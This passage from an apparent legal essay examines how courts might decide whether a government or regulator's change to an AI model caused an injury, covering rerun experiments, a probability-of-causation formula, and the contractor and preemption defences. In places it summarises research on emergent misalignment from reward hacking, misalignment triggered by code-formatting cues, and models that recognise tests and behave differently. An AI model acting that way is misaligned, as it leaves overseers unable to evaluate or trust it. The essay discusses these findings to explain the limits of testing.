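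The experts would first restore both versions in full, including the weights, standing instructions, filters and tools. They would then rebuild the incident from the whole conversation and any files, web pages or tool results that the model received. Before running anything, both sides would agree on what counts as a failure. The experts would run the incident the same number of times on each version, and graders would score the results without knowing which version produced them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has suggested similar experiments.

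If the developer could choose how to make the change, it helps to test a third version alongside the old and new ones. Suppose a ministry orders a model that refuses less, and the developer overtrains it. In 10,000 runs each, the old version fails twice, the supplied version fails five times, and a version trained for a shorter period, which also satisfies the ministry, fails twice. The retraining caused the extra failures, and the developer would not have retrained the model without the order. But the developer could have obeyed without causing those failures, which weakens its case for blaming the ministry.

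The experts must also test their baseline. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) compares open models trained on coding tasks they could pass by cheating with models trained the same way but without the chance to cheat. One of these comparison models also became slightly more misaligned. If the researchers had assumed it was unaffected, they would have attributed too much of the misalignment to cheating.

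### From failure rates to a probability

Call the old version's failure rate p0 and the new version's p1. In N comparable uses, the new version fails about p1 × N times, and the old version would have failed about p0 × N times. Suppose that the change never prevents a failure, so the new version also fails wherever the old one would have done. Then p0 × N of the new version's failures would have happened anyway, and the remaining (p1 − p0) × N would not. Dividing those extra failures by all the new version's failures gives the probability of causation, the chance that a given failure would not have happened without the change:

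probability of causation = (p1 − p0) / p1

If the old version fails twice in 10,000 runs and the new one five times, the formula gives (5 − 2) / 5, or 60%. In an ordinary civil case the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. The formula exceeds 50% only if the failure rate more than doubles. A rise from two failures to three gives 33%, and a rise to four gives exactly 50%, which is still not enough.

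Some compensation schemes are more generous. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes a rule for radiation exposure that pays a claim once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm. A rise from two to four would meet that rule. Hilbert also notes that courts divide responsibility by a rule rather than by precise probabilities. A 60% probability of causation therefore does not make the overseer liable for 60% of the loss.

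The formula is valid only if both versions face the same conditions and the graders apply the same standard to both. The rates must also fit the incident, because an average over all users may be far too low or too high for one conversation.

The assumption that the change never prevents a failure is often false, but correcting it helps the claimant. Suppose the change prevented both of the old version's failures and caused five new ones. The rates would still be two and five, but the true probability would be 100% because the change caused all five. The formula therefore gives a minimum, here 60%. For the same reason, a developer or overseer can't prove that a change was harmless merely by showing that the failure rate less than doubled.

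### Where the test fails

Testing whether a change caused a rare failure takes a very large number of runs. Suppose the two and five failures came from a single test with 10,000 runs on each version. If the versions were identical, the new one would still have five or more of the seven failures about 23% of the time. With 100,000 runs each and the same failure rates, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of causation would run from about 33% to 76%. It would take roughly a million runs each to narrow that to between 53% and 66%. Civil courts don't require 95% confidence, but they should hesitate to decide a case on seven failures.

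The formula can also mislead when the old version never fails in testing. With no failures in 10,000 runs it gives 100%, but the old version's true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. If the new version's rate is five in 10,000, the probability that the change caused the failure could be as low as 40%. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, and running a short text conversation a million times may be affordable. Repeating an agent's long task that often is much less practical, and AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 had only 122 runs.

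Developers also tend to release several changes together. If an update contains a filter that a regulator ordered and retraining that the developer wanted, the experts need to test four versions: one with neither change, one with only the filter, one with only the retraining, and one with both. They may find that the failure rate rises only when the two are combined, in which case both are causes. Ten changes would have 1,024 combinations, so the experts would have to guess which ones to test.

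People also adapt to a changed model. A user who meets a stricter filter may keep rephrasing a request until it gets through, sending messages the old model would never have received. Replaying the recorded conversation therefore doesn't show how the user would have dealt with the old model. Material on the web can change too. Willison (2025) quotes a later xAI statement that Grok 4, which had no surname, searched the web when users asked for one, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. A rerun with live web access would therefore have found publicity from the first incident.

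If the old version no longer exists, the developer cannot rely on retraining to recreate it. Training with the same data and method can produce very different results by chance, as it did with the three open models that became misaligned in only one of two runs.

Finally, a model may behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. If only the new version recognises the rerun as a test and behaves well, the comparison will understate the effect of the change.

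Some failures can also appear only in particular contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when its standing instructions told it to format its answer as Python code. Wang and colleagues had found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger it with code-related cues after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Someone who reruns the model without one line of the original context could therefore wrongly conclude that the overseer's change didn't cause the failure.

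### A safer model can still cause an injury

An overseer's change can make a model safer overall and still cause the injury before the court. Suppose a regulator orders a filter against dangerous chemistry advice. In a million conversations, such advice injures 100 people under the old system and 20 under the new one. But the filter also blocks first-aid advice about poisons, which harms ten people who would have been safe under the old system. Total injuries fall from 100 to 30. For the ten people who needed first aid, the old failure rate was zero, so the probability of causation is 100%.

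The 80 people whom the filter protected do not appear in the case and probably don't know that it protected them. Airbags, which saved many lives but killed some passengers, raised the same difficulty. The lower total is a good argument that the regulator and the developer acted reasonably, but it does not change what caused these ten injuries.

The experts therefore have to count the particular kind of failure that hurt the claimant, because an overall score can hide it. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of retrained models with identical overall misalignment rates, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. But anyone who defines the failure after the event can fit the definition to the result. In the original GPT-4o experiment, the misalignment rate was more than three times as high on the questions the researchers picked afterwards.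 Agreeing on the definition before the rerun protects both sides.

### Looking inside the two versions

Researchers can also compare the two models' internal activity, a method called model diffing. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They narrowed these to ten by strengthening and weakening them to see which affected the answers. The most influential feature seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models.

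Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers traced the features to stories about villains and domination in the kind of web text that developers use for initial training. An overseer could use this finding to argue that its change merely strengthened something the developer had already put into the model. The developer could reply that the feature did no harm until the overseer intervened, and both could be right under the "but for" test.

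Researchers have had some success predicting a change's effects before making it. Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68–78% of the cases their method flagged, without steering the model. Su and colleagues could estimate, before running unlearning, which knowledge it would damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the original model's internal activity partly predicts how individual answers will turn out after harmful training. As such forecasts improve, a developer or overseer that did not attempt one will find it harder to call the damage unforeseeable.

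None of these methods can yet establish why a model gave a particular answer to a particular person. They describe average tendencies over a set of prompts, and most require access to the weights of both versions. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations based on stored characters, the intentions implied by the training data, and the training process itself. They say nobody has been able to test these explanations against one another because each rests on different models and data. For now, an internal comparison can support a rerun by showing how the change could plausibly have led to the failure, but it can't replace the rerun.

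### The records a court would need

The developer holds most of the evidence. It has the weights of both versions, if it kept them, along with the old instructions, the filter settings, the training data and its own test results. It also has the log of which version was live when, which is needed to establish which model the victim used. xAI has promised to publish Grok's instructions, which would make one part of this evidence public, but the July incident began when an update to other code brought back old instructions.

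Hilbert discusses a remedy for this imbalance, in which the court presumes that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The company then has to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A developer that blames an overseer also has a reason to keep the old version, because without that version it will struggle to show that the change made matters worse.

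The overseer holds the order, its correspondence with the developer, and any tests it ran before approving the change. If the overseer edited the model or its safeguards directly, it may be the only party that knows exactly what it did. The customer usually has the conversation, the files the model received, and evidence of the losses the failure caused.

In military use, the evidence may be split so that neither side can run the test alone. If a retrained version of Claude Gov failed in an operation, Anthropic could supply the old and new weights, but only the Pentagon could supply the records of the incident. A court would need both, and the Pentagon might well refuse to release its records on national security grounds.

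## When does following a government specification protect the developer?

A developer that built what the US government specified can sometimes avoid paying for harm, even if tests show that the specified change caused it. But the government must have chosen the particular feature that caused the harm, and it has rarely been that specific with AI companies.

Courts developed this rule, known as the government contractor defence, in cases about river works, military aircraft and levees, so lawyers have to work out from those cases how it would apply to an AI model.

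### From river dikes to a helicopter hatch

In 1940 the Supreme Court decided *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* The company had built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract to improve navigation. The dikes diverted the current towards the Nebraska shore, where it carried away about 95 acres of the Yearsleys' land. The Court held that the company was not liable, because Congress had validly authorised the project and the company had done what the government directed. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or the government had no power to grant it. The Court added that if the erosion amounted to a taking of property, the owners could claim compensation from the government.

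The modern defence comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, over the escape hatch, which opened outwards and so could not be opened against the water pressure. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

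He had also argued that Sikorsky had repaired the flight controls badly. An appeals court rejected that claim because the Navy had worked on the same device and he had not shown whose work was at fault. If both a developer and an overseer had altered a model, someone injured by it could face the same difficulty.

No statute protected Sikorsky from the claim about the hatch, but the Court, by five votes to four, derived a defence from the government's own immunity. Under the discretionary function exception, nobody can sue the United States over its officials' policy judgements. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design is such a judgement, since it may mean trading safety for combat effectiveness. If victims could sue the contractor over the same choice, he argued, contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk, and the government would end up paying for a decision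 that Congress had said it should not have to pay for.

A supplier of military equipment therefore avoids state-law liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier told the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official considered the feature. Scalia added the third because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger to save the contract.

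The Court rejected a stricter test that would have required a contractor who played a significant part in the design to tell the government about the risks and any known alternatives. Scalia did not want to discourage contractors from helping with design. The choice of test matters for AI developers, who know their models best and will often draft the specification themselves. They can still use the defence if the government properly considered the draft.

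Two of Scalia's examples show when the defence does not apply. If an official orders a stock helicopter by its model number, the government has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens, so the manufacturer remains liable. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can supply that capacity and also include a safety feature that state law requires. Sikorsky, by contrast, could not have delivered both the hatch the government specified and the hatch that Boyle's father said state law required.

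Justice William Brennan, in dissent, objected that Congress had considered bills to protect contractors and passed none. He thought the defence would reward a contractor for missing an obvious flaw as long as an official approved the plans, perhaps without noticing the flaw or having the expertise to find it. It would block claims by anyone the product injured, including children, had the helicopter crashed on a beach. He also argued that liability encourages manufacturers to build safer equipment, so the government might gain more from avoiding accidents than it lost through higher prices. He distinguished *Yearsley* because the contractor there had followed the government's plan, whereas Sikorsky had helped to write the plan it followed.

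Brennan's point about expertise is especially strong for AI, because a developer usually knows far more about its model than the official who approves it. But his view did not prevail, and the three conditions are still the law.

### What courts accept as approval

Later courts have taken Brennan's worry about rubber-stamp approval seriously. They ask whether officials actually examined the feature that caused the injury, though officials need not have approved that feature before the first sale.

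In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries, Inc* (1993), a pilot ejected from an F-111 fighter and injured his spine when a parachute cable snapped. The Air Force had originally specified only the cable's dimensions and strength. By 1980, its investigators knew that the steel would corrode if anything cut the coating, but the Air Force bought replacements of the same kind and told maintenance crews to be careful. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that reordering the cable while knowing of the flaw counted as approval, and the manufacturers won.

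The same court ruled in 2008 for the manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans blamed their illnesses on dioxin, a toxic contaminant that formed during production. The military had not asked for dioxin, but the court concluded that it had kept ordering the herbicide while knowing the relevant dangers. The ruling did not entitle the manufacturers to repayment from the government, and two of them had already failed in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) to recover what they had spent on an earlier settlement.

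Officials don't have to consider every way an approved design might fail. In *Determan v. The Boeing Company* (2019), the parents of a man killed in an Osprey aircraft blamed the system that filters the air entering its engines. They argued that the government had never approved the effects of a particular kind of sand on that system. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the argument because the government had approved the system's detailed design.

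In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010), by contrast, long consultation with officials did not help the contractor. Washington Group International (WGI) had cleared an industrial site beside a New Orleans canal for the Army Corps of Engineers and filled in the holes this left. The Corps and WGI exchanged comments on WGI's plans until they agreed. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, levees failed in two places near the site, and the claimants argued that WGI had filled the holes poorly, which let water seep under the levees.

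The US Army Corps of Engineers required its contractor, WGI, to use clean, uncontaminated fill that was free of debris, and to lay it in layers and compact it. But the Corps didn't specify what the fill should be made of or how dense it had to be, and it waived compaction tests. The judges held that WGI had made the important choices itself, so it could not use the government contractor defence. They did not decide whether WGI's work had caused the flood.

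WGI argued that the Corps had deliberately left the details open. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because it would let the government turn any vague instruction into a precise one by saying that it had meant to be vague. An AI developer would probably get the same answer if it relied on Executive Order 14319 on ideologically neutral models, whose terms are deliberately loose. The loose terms make the order easier to satisfy, but they also weaken the developer's defence if the model injures someone.

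A contractor with a defence to a design claim can still be liable for inadequate warnings. In *Lewis*, the Second Circuit repeated an earlier ruling that a contract requirement displaces only the matching duty under state law. If the government specifies a part but takes no interest in its label, the supplier may still have to warn users. Courts generally ask the same three questions about the warnings: whether the government decided what they should contain, whether the supplier gave them, and whether the supplier told the government about dangers the government did not know about.

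### The Supreme Court's decisions of 2026

In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, the Supreme Court considered when a contractor can appeal. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado under a federal contract. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued over two of its work policies. Detainees had to clean the common areas without pay, and those who did not could face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. GEO also paid detainees $1 a day for other work, such as preparing food. GEO relied on *Yearsley*, but the trial judge found that the contract did not require it to adopt either policy.

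GEO wanted to appeal before any trial. On February 25, 2026, all nine justices held that it could not. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for seven of them, explained that *Yearsley* protects a contractor only because it acted lawfully. The rule is therefore a defence to liability, which an appeals court can review after the trial, whereas an immunity would spare the contractor a trial. The government's own immunity does not pass to its contractors. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito disagreed with parts of her reasoning but accepted the result.

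An AI developer may therefore have to disclose documents and go through a trial before it can appeal a ruling that the government's instructions do not protect it. The law firm Wiley, in *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* (2026), expects this to lead more people to sue contractors and to strengthen their position in settlement negotiations. A trial judge can still allow an early appeal on a legal question that would decide much of the case, but judges rarely do.

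The second decision, the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), narrowed the protection itself. In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Fluor provided services on the base, and Nayeb worked for one of its subcontractors. The military wanted its contractors to hire Afghans, and it had cleared Nayeb despite knowing about his past involvement with the Taliban.

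Fluor had to escort Nayeb whenever he was away from his work site, but on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. He had built the bomb with tools he did not need for his job. Army investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted Nayeb, suffered brain injuries that left him permanently disabled. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

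The lower courts dismissed the case, ruling that federal law preempted claims arising from combat operations under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed its instructions. On April 22 the justices rejected that rule, six to three. Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed it to do the very thing at issue in the claim. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave them unsupervised. Thomas compared the contract to the one for the air conditioner, in which the government asks for a result and lets the contractor decide how to achieve it.

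Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so state law should not apply in such a case. Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base. A jury might therefore have to judge the Army's decisions, and Fluor might demand sensitive documents and question commanders. Alito also noted that the military is immune from suit, so under South Carolina's rule of joint and several liability Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the military was partly at fault.

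His concern about secrecy would also apply to an AI model that failed in a military operation. But the majority would not deny injured people a remedy on that ground without a statute. Congress could pass one, as it did for contractors that test atomic weapons, or it could write the majority's limits into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) sets out these options, as well as leaving the matter to the courts.

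### Is "refuse fewer lawful requests" a precise specification?

Suppose the military's medical service complains that a model refuses too many lawful questions about drugs. The developer retrains it. A nurse then asks about a dose, the model gives a dangerous figure without suggesting that she check it, and a patient dies. Whether the developer can use the government specification as a defence depends largely on how the military worded its request.

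If the military asked only for fewer refusals, the developer would almost certainly fail the first condition, because it chose the training examples, the method and the point at which to stop. It could have met the request with a model that answered the question and told the nurse to check the dose. The military would have ordered only a result, and in *Hencely* the Supreme Court confirmed that such an order does not protect a contractor from a claim about how it achieved that result.

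A specified change would put the developer in a much stronger position. Suppose the military wrote the standing instructions itself and told the model to give doses without asking the user to confirm them. If the patient's family argues that the model should have asked the nurse for confirmation, the developer can reply that the contract forbade exactly that. The developer is in the same position as Sikorsky with its hatch, provided it followed the instruction and told the military what it knew about the danger.

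A numerical target, such as a military requirement that the model answer at least 98% of 5,000 test questions, is harder to classify. It is measurable, and in the Katrina case the Fifth Circuit gave a required density of 95% as an example of a standard the Corps could have set. But the target leaves the training method open, and in *Determan* the Ninth Circuit distinguished approving a detailed design from approving performance standards. The developer might have a defence against a complaint that the model answered one of the required questions, but it would have a much weaker one against a complaint that careless training had made the answers wrong.

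The military could instead approve the exact training data and settings. If this training then damaged behaviour in an unrelated field, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, the developer could argue that it is still protected, because officials have to examine the design feature but don't have to foresee every defect that results from it. In the Katrina case, the features were the fill and the method of compaction, and the seepage was the alleged consequence. By analogy, the training data would be the feature and the damage in the unrelated field would be the consequence.

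The patient's family would say that the relevant feature is how the model answers questions about doses, which no official considered. I think a court could reasonably accept either this description or the developer's. The family's fits the purpose of the defence better, since an official who didn't know that the training might affect medical advice can hardly have decided to accept that risk. However, what judges have said about aircraft and levees is closer to the developer's description.

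The rerun test can also help show whether the military contract conflicted with state law. If a version trained for a shorter time meets the military's requirements without giving dangerous doses, the developer could have obeyed both and would struggle to claim that they conflicted. If every version that follows the specification has the same fault, the claim is much more convincing.

Even a precise specification protects the developer only if the government genuinely approved it. Nobody can read a model's weights the way an aircraft engineer reads a drawing, so an official would have to examine the training data, the standing instructions and test results for the behaviour in question. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude Gov and sends Anthropic feedback, which is more than a rubber stamp. But general approval of the model would not show that anyone had considered its advice on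 doses.

Some new technology may be impossible to specify so precisely. In *Has the law of products liability kept up*, Skubisz-Gonzalez gives the example of the US Army's mixed-reality headset. The Army judged the headset by whether soldiers accepted it, but a 2022 audit found that the product description contained no measure of acceptance. Anduril took over the contract from Microsoft in 2025 and now supplies software to run on Microsoft's hardware. If the software and hardware fail to work together, it may be unclear which company is responsible. A developer whose model runs inside another company's military system could face both problems.

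### What it means for variable output to conform

Unlike a hatch built to specification, which opens the same way every time, a model can give a nurse a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. Whether the model conforms to its specification therefore depends on what the specification covers.

Conformity is easiest to prove if the specification covers the components themselves. The developer can then show that it installed the approved instruction text, filter settings and weights. A dangerous answer would not mean that the product failed to conform, just as the copilot's death did not mean that Sikorsky had built the wrong hatch. A deployed copy of Claude does not change on its own, which helps the developer. But if an engineer later adds a tool or rewrites the instructions, the system no longer matches the approved configuration.

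Conformity is harder to prove if the specification covers behaviour. If a contract says that the model must always tell users to check a dose, one omission is a breach. A contract might instead allow at most one omission in 1,000 answers. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit, the developer would need about 3,000 test questions with no omissions, and the questions would have to resemble those that nurses ask. A model with a true rate of one omission in 2,000 answers would conform, but it would still make about 500 omissions in a million answers.

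Such a limit helps the developer meet the second condition but not the first. The developer can do better than one omission in 1,000, so the limit doesn't conflict with a state-law duty to be more careful. To meet the first condition, the developer would have to show that the government chose the design that causes the omissions, perhaps because the alternatives answered too slowly in an emergency. An official may be reluctant to put that choice in writing.

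Government testing can help prove that a product meets its specifications. In *Determan*, the Ninth Circuit relied on the government's certification that the aircraft matched its specifications, and cited an earlier ruling that certification after careful scrutiny is sufficient. Testing is less reassuring for AI, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A certificate for the weights and settings would still be good evidence that the developer delivered the right files, but weaker evidence of how the model behaves in a hospital.

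### Warning of side effects that nobody can predict

The third condition covers dangers that the supplier knew about, so as worded, a developer does not lose the defence simply because it failed to predict a side effect. Brennan objected to this feature, which could discourage testing, because a developer that never checks how retraining has affected medical advice has nothing to disclose, while one that does check may find a problem that puts the contract at risk.

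Developers still have other reasons to test. They need the results to show that the model conforms to the specification, and not knowing about a danger doesn't protect them if the specification was too vague. Research also keeps adding to what they know. Since 2025 they have known that narrow training can have broad effects, but officials who follow AI research know this too, so a general warning that retraining may have unexpected consequences would add little. If a developer's own tests show that dangerous dosing errors have doubled, however, it should report that specific finding before the military approves the model.

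The supplier doesn't have to warn the government about dangers the government already knows about. In *Lewis*, the Second Circuit assessed the government's knowledge at the time of the reorder, when the Air Force knew more about the corroding cables than the manufacturers did. A developer should therefore update its warnings whenever a government customer buys a new version or renews an old one. Testing by a public institute could help establish what the government knew, but a court might not assume that a hospital procurement officer had read a report held by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

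Amodei's emails to the Pentagon about lethal autonomous weapons are a good example of a warning. If Anthropic had signed the contract and someone had died because Claude was unreliable, the emails would have helped the company meet this condition, but not the other two. The "any lawful use" clause removed restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude but did not specify how Claude should choose a target.

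### Is a commercial model a stock product?

When an agency buys the same stock model as everyone else, the developer will usually be liable for the model's faults on the same terms as with any other customer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, began with the ordinary commercial Claude, and nothing suggests that it had chosen how the model handled particular requests.

Later changes can make the model less of a stock product. Claude Gov has a monitor that cannot intervene, unlike the safeguards on commercial versions. If the Pentagon specified that design and a victim claims the monitor should have blocked a request, Anthropic would at least have an argument under *Boyle*. The argument would not cover a fault that Claude Gov shared with the commercial model, because courts assess each feature separately.

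*Lewis* gives developers another way to avoid having a model treated as a stock product. If an agency investigates a flaw in a commercial model and then deliberately orders the same version again, the developer can argue that the agency approved the flaw. An automatic subscription renewal would be much weaker evidence of approval, because it doesn't show that anyone made a decision. Approval of one version is also weak evidence that the agency approved the next if the developer retrained the model in between.

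Many AI products may not count as equipment. *Boyle* concerned the purchase of a helicopter, and courts disagree about whether its test covers contracts for services. A model that the developer hands over and can no longer access looks like equipment, while a chatbot that the developer runs on its own computers and updates every few weeks looks more like a service. For a service, the developer might have to rely on *Yearsley* and show that it did exactly what the government had validly authorised.

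Where the lawsuit is filed may also matter. According to Wiley's overview, federal appeals courts for three regions have applied *Boyle* to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit has generally limited it to military equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. If either were sued there over a model for a civilian agency, it could lose the defence before a judge considered the three conditions.

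### Why the defence suits a buyer better than a regulator

The reasoning in *Boyle* depends on the government being a customer. If the Pentagon orders a risky feature, the developer can add its expected legal costs to the price the Pentagon pays. If a regulator orders the same feature in every model on sale, the developer and its customers bear those costs. The government may pay a little more for the models it buys itself, but Brennan thought such indirect costs were a poor reason to override state law even in *Boyle*, and they are a weaker reason here.

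A regulated company's constitutional argument is weaker too. Federal procurement is one of the few areas in which judges will displace state law without a statute telling them to, and state law ordinarily governs compensation for injuries. A regulated company also has trouble using *Yearsley* because it is running its own business, whereas the contractor in that case was building dikes for a government project.

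Oddly, this defence protects a company under a binding regulatory order less than it protects a contractor, even though the company has less choice. A contractor can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did, although refusing may have serious consequences.

The pre-release reviews under Executive Order 14409 fall between buying and regulating. Officials may examine a model closely and still not buy it, leaving the developer with an approval but no procurement contract. Even if another agency later buys the model, the developer would have to show that the review covered the feature that caused the injury. Congress had to pass a statute, the SAFETY Act of 2002, to extend a form of the defence to approved anti-terrorism products sold to private customers.

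The defence also covers only federal decisions. It would not help xAI with a filter California's attorney general demanded, or OpenAI with a change the Italian data protection authority ordered. Those companies would have to argue that the order displaced the victim's claim, or that their product was not defective because it met the legal requirements.

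## Does obeying a regulator's order protect the developer?

Obeying a regulator protects a developer best when the order left it no lawful way to avoid the harm. A company that has only met a minimum standard usually remains liable, while one that had to use an exact design or warning can often defeat a claim over the harm.

In the United States the developer would rely mainly on preemption, the rule that federal law can displace claims under state law. Congress can say in a statute that the statute displaces such claims (express preemption). Even without such a clause, federal law displaces a state claim if the company could not have obeyed both federal and state law, or if the claim would obstruct a federal policy. Courts treat a verdict as a kind of legal requirement here, because a jury that holds a company liable for leaving out a warning is in effect telling it to add one. The developer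 can also argue that its product is not defective, or that it is not liable, because the product met the legal requirements (the regulatory compliance defence).

The rules were developed for cars, medicines, medical devices and pesticides. The filter against dangerous chemistry advice, which also blocks first aid advice for poisoning, illustrates how they might apply to AI. If a child swallows a cleaning product, the model refuses to help, and the delay injures the child, the developer's liability depends on what the regulator told it to do.

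### A minimum standard

Suppose the regulator requires every model to refuse at least 95% of a set of dangerous requests, and a developer meets that target with a filter that also blocks first-aid advice. The developer could have met the target with a better filter, so it can't say that the law made it block the advice.

American courts generally treat compliance with a regulator's safety standard as evidence that a product was safe, but not as proof. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, takes this position. Similarly, under the federal car safety statute, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law, the law judges develop through their decisions.

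Some states give manufacturers more protection. In Texas, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk in question. A claimant can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information while the government was setting it. A developer that knew its filter blocked first-aid advice and didn't tell the government might therefore lose this protection.

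### Official approval

Approval protects a company much more if the authority examined the relevant risk and then barred the company from changing the product without permission, as two Supreme Court cases about medical devices show.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a pacemaker that had failed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed Medtronic to sell it because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. Equivalence reviews averaged about 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 for a full safety review. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had checked the pacemaker's similarity to older devices and not required any particular design.

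In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation, and he claimed that its design and label were defective. He lost by eight votes to one. The FDA had approved that specific device as safe and effective after the full review, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting its safety without going back to the agency. A statute also barred states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones.

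The result was different for medicines, even though the FDA also reviews them thoroughly. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The FDA had approved a label that warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld the verdict in her favour by six votes to three. FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen a warning at once and seek approval afterwards, and Wyeth had not shown that the agency would have rejected the change.

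The latest decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), concerns the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, after using Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly found that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without one.

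On June 25, 2026, the Court rejected Durnell's claim by seven votes to two. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that Monsanto had to use the approved label until the EPA accepted or required a new one, and that the verdict required a different label. The decision was a major victory for Monsanto's owner, Bayer, which faced thousands of similar lawsuits, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

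Durnell had argued that Missouri and federal law required the same thing, an adequate warning. Kavanaugh thought this compared the two laws far too generally and ignored the EPA's decision about this particular label. If the child's family argued that everyone agrees a model should be safe, an AI developer covered by a similar statute could likewise point to the exact filter the agency had approved.

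Kavanaugh also explained why an agency's approval does not cover everything about a product. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court did not throw out labelling claims by farmers who said a pesticide had damaged their crops. Kavanaugh distinguished that case from one about health risks the EPA had studied, because the EPA had not reviewed whether the farmers' pesticide worked as promised. By the same reasoning, an agency's approval of a model's resistance to chemical-weapons requests would not cover the model's first-aid advice.

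Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disagreed about how much federal law had constrained Monsanto. She concluded that approval could not settle whether a label was adequate, because the pesticide statute says that registration is no defence to an offence under it. She also noted that the EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval at least six times, once for another Bayer subsidiary. Kavanaugh answered that Durnell would lose even if Monsanto could have added the warning itself, because federal law did not require one.

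Wyeth lost because it could have changed its label, which mattered because no express clause barred state claims over prescription drug warnings. Monsanto had such a clause, so its freedom to act mattered less. Without an express clause for AI, a developer will generally have to prove a real conflict between the order and the victim's claim.

The pre-release reviews under Executive Order 14409 resemble the pacemaker and Phenergan cases more than the catheter or Roundup cases, because no preemption clause backs the reviews and nothing known about them stops a developer from improving a model after release. Justice Clarence Thomas raised a further difficulty in a separate opinion in *Durnell*, questioning whether an agency's decision counts as one of the federal "Laws" that the Constitution makes supreme. He accepted that state law should probably not force a company to contradict a federal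 rule that has the force of law. An informal request for a stricter filter has much less force than such a rule.

### An order that leaves a choice

If a regulator orders a result and the developer picks a method that hurts someone, the order normally gives the developer little protection. The one important exception is when the government wanted companies to have that choice of method as part of its policy.

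The exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000). Alexis Geier was injured in 1992 while driving a 1987 Honda Accord with her seat belt on. She argued that the car's design was defective because it had no airbag. The federal standard required manufacturers to fit some of their 1987 cars with passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part, but let them choose between airbags, automatic belts and other devices.

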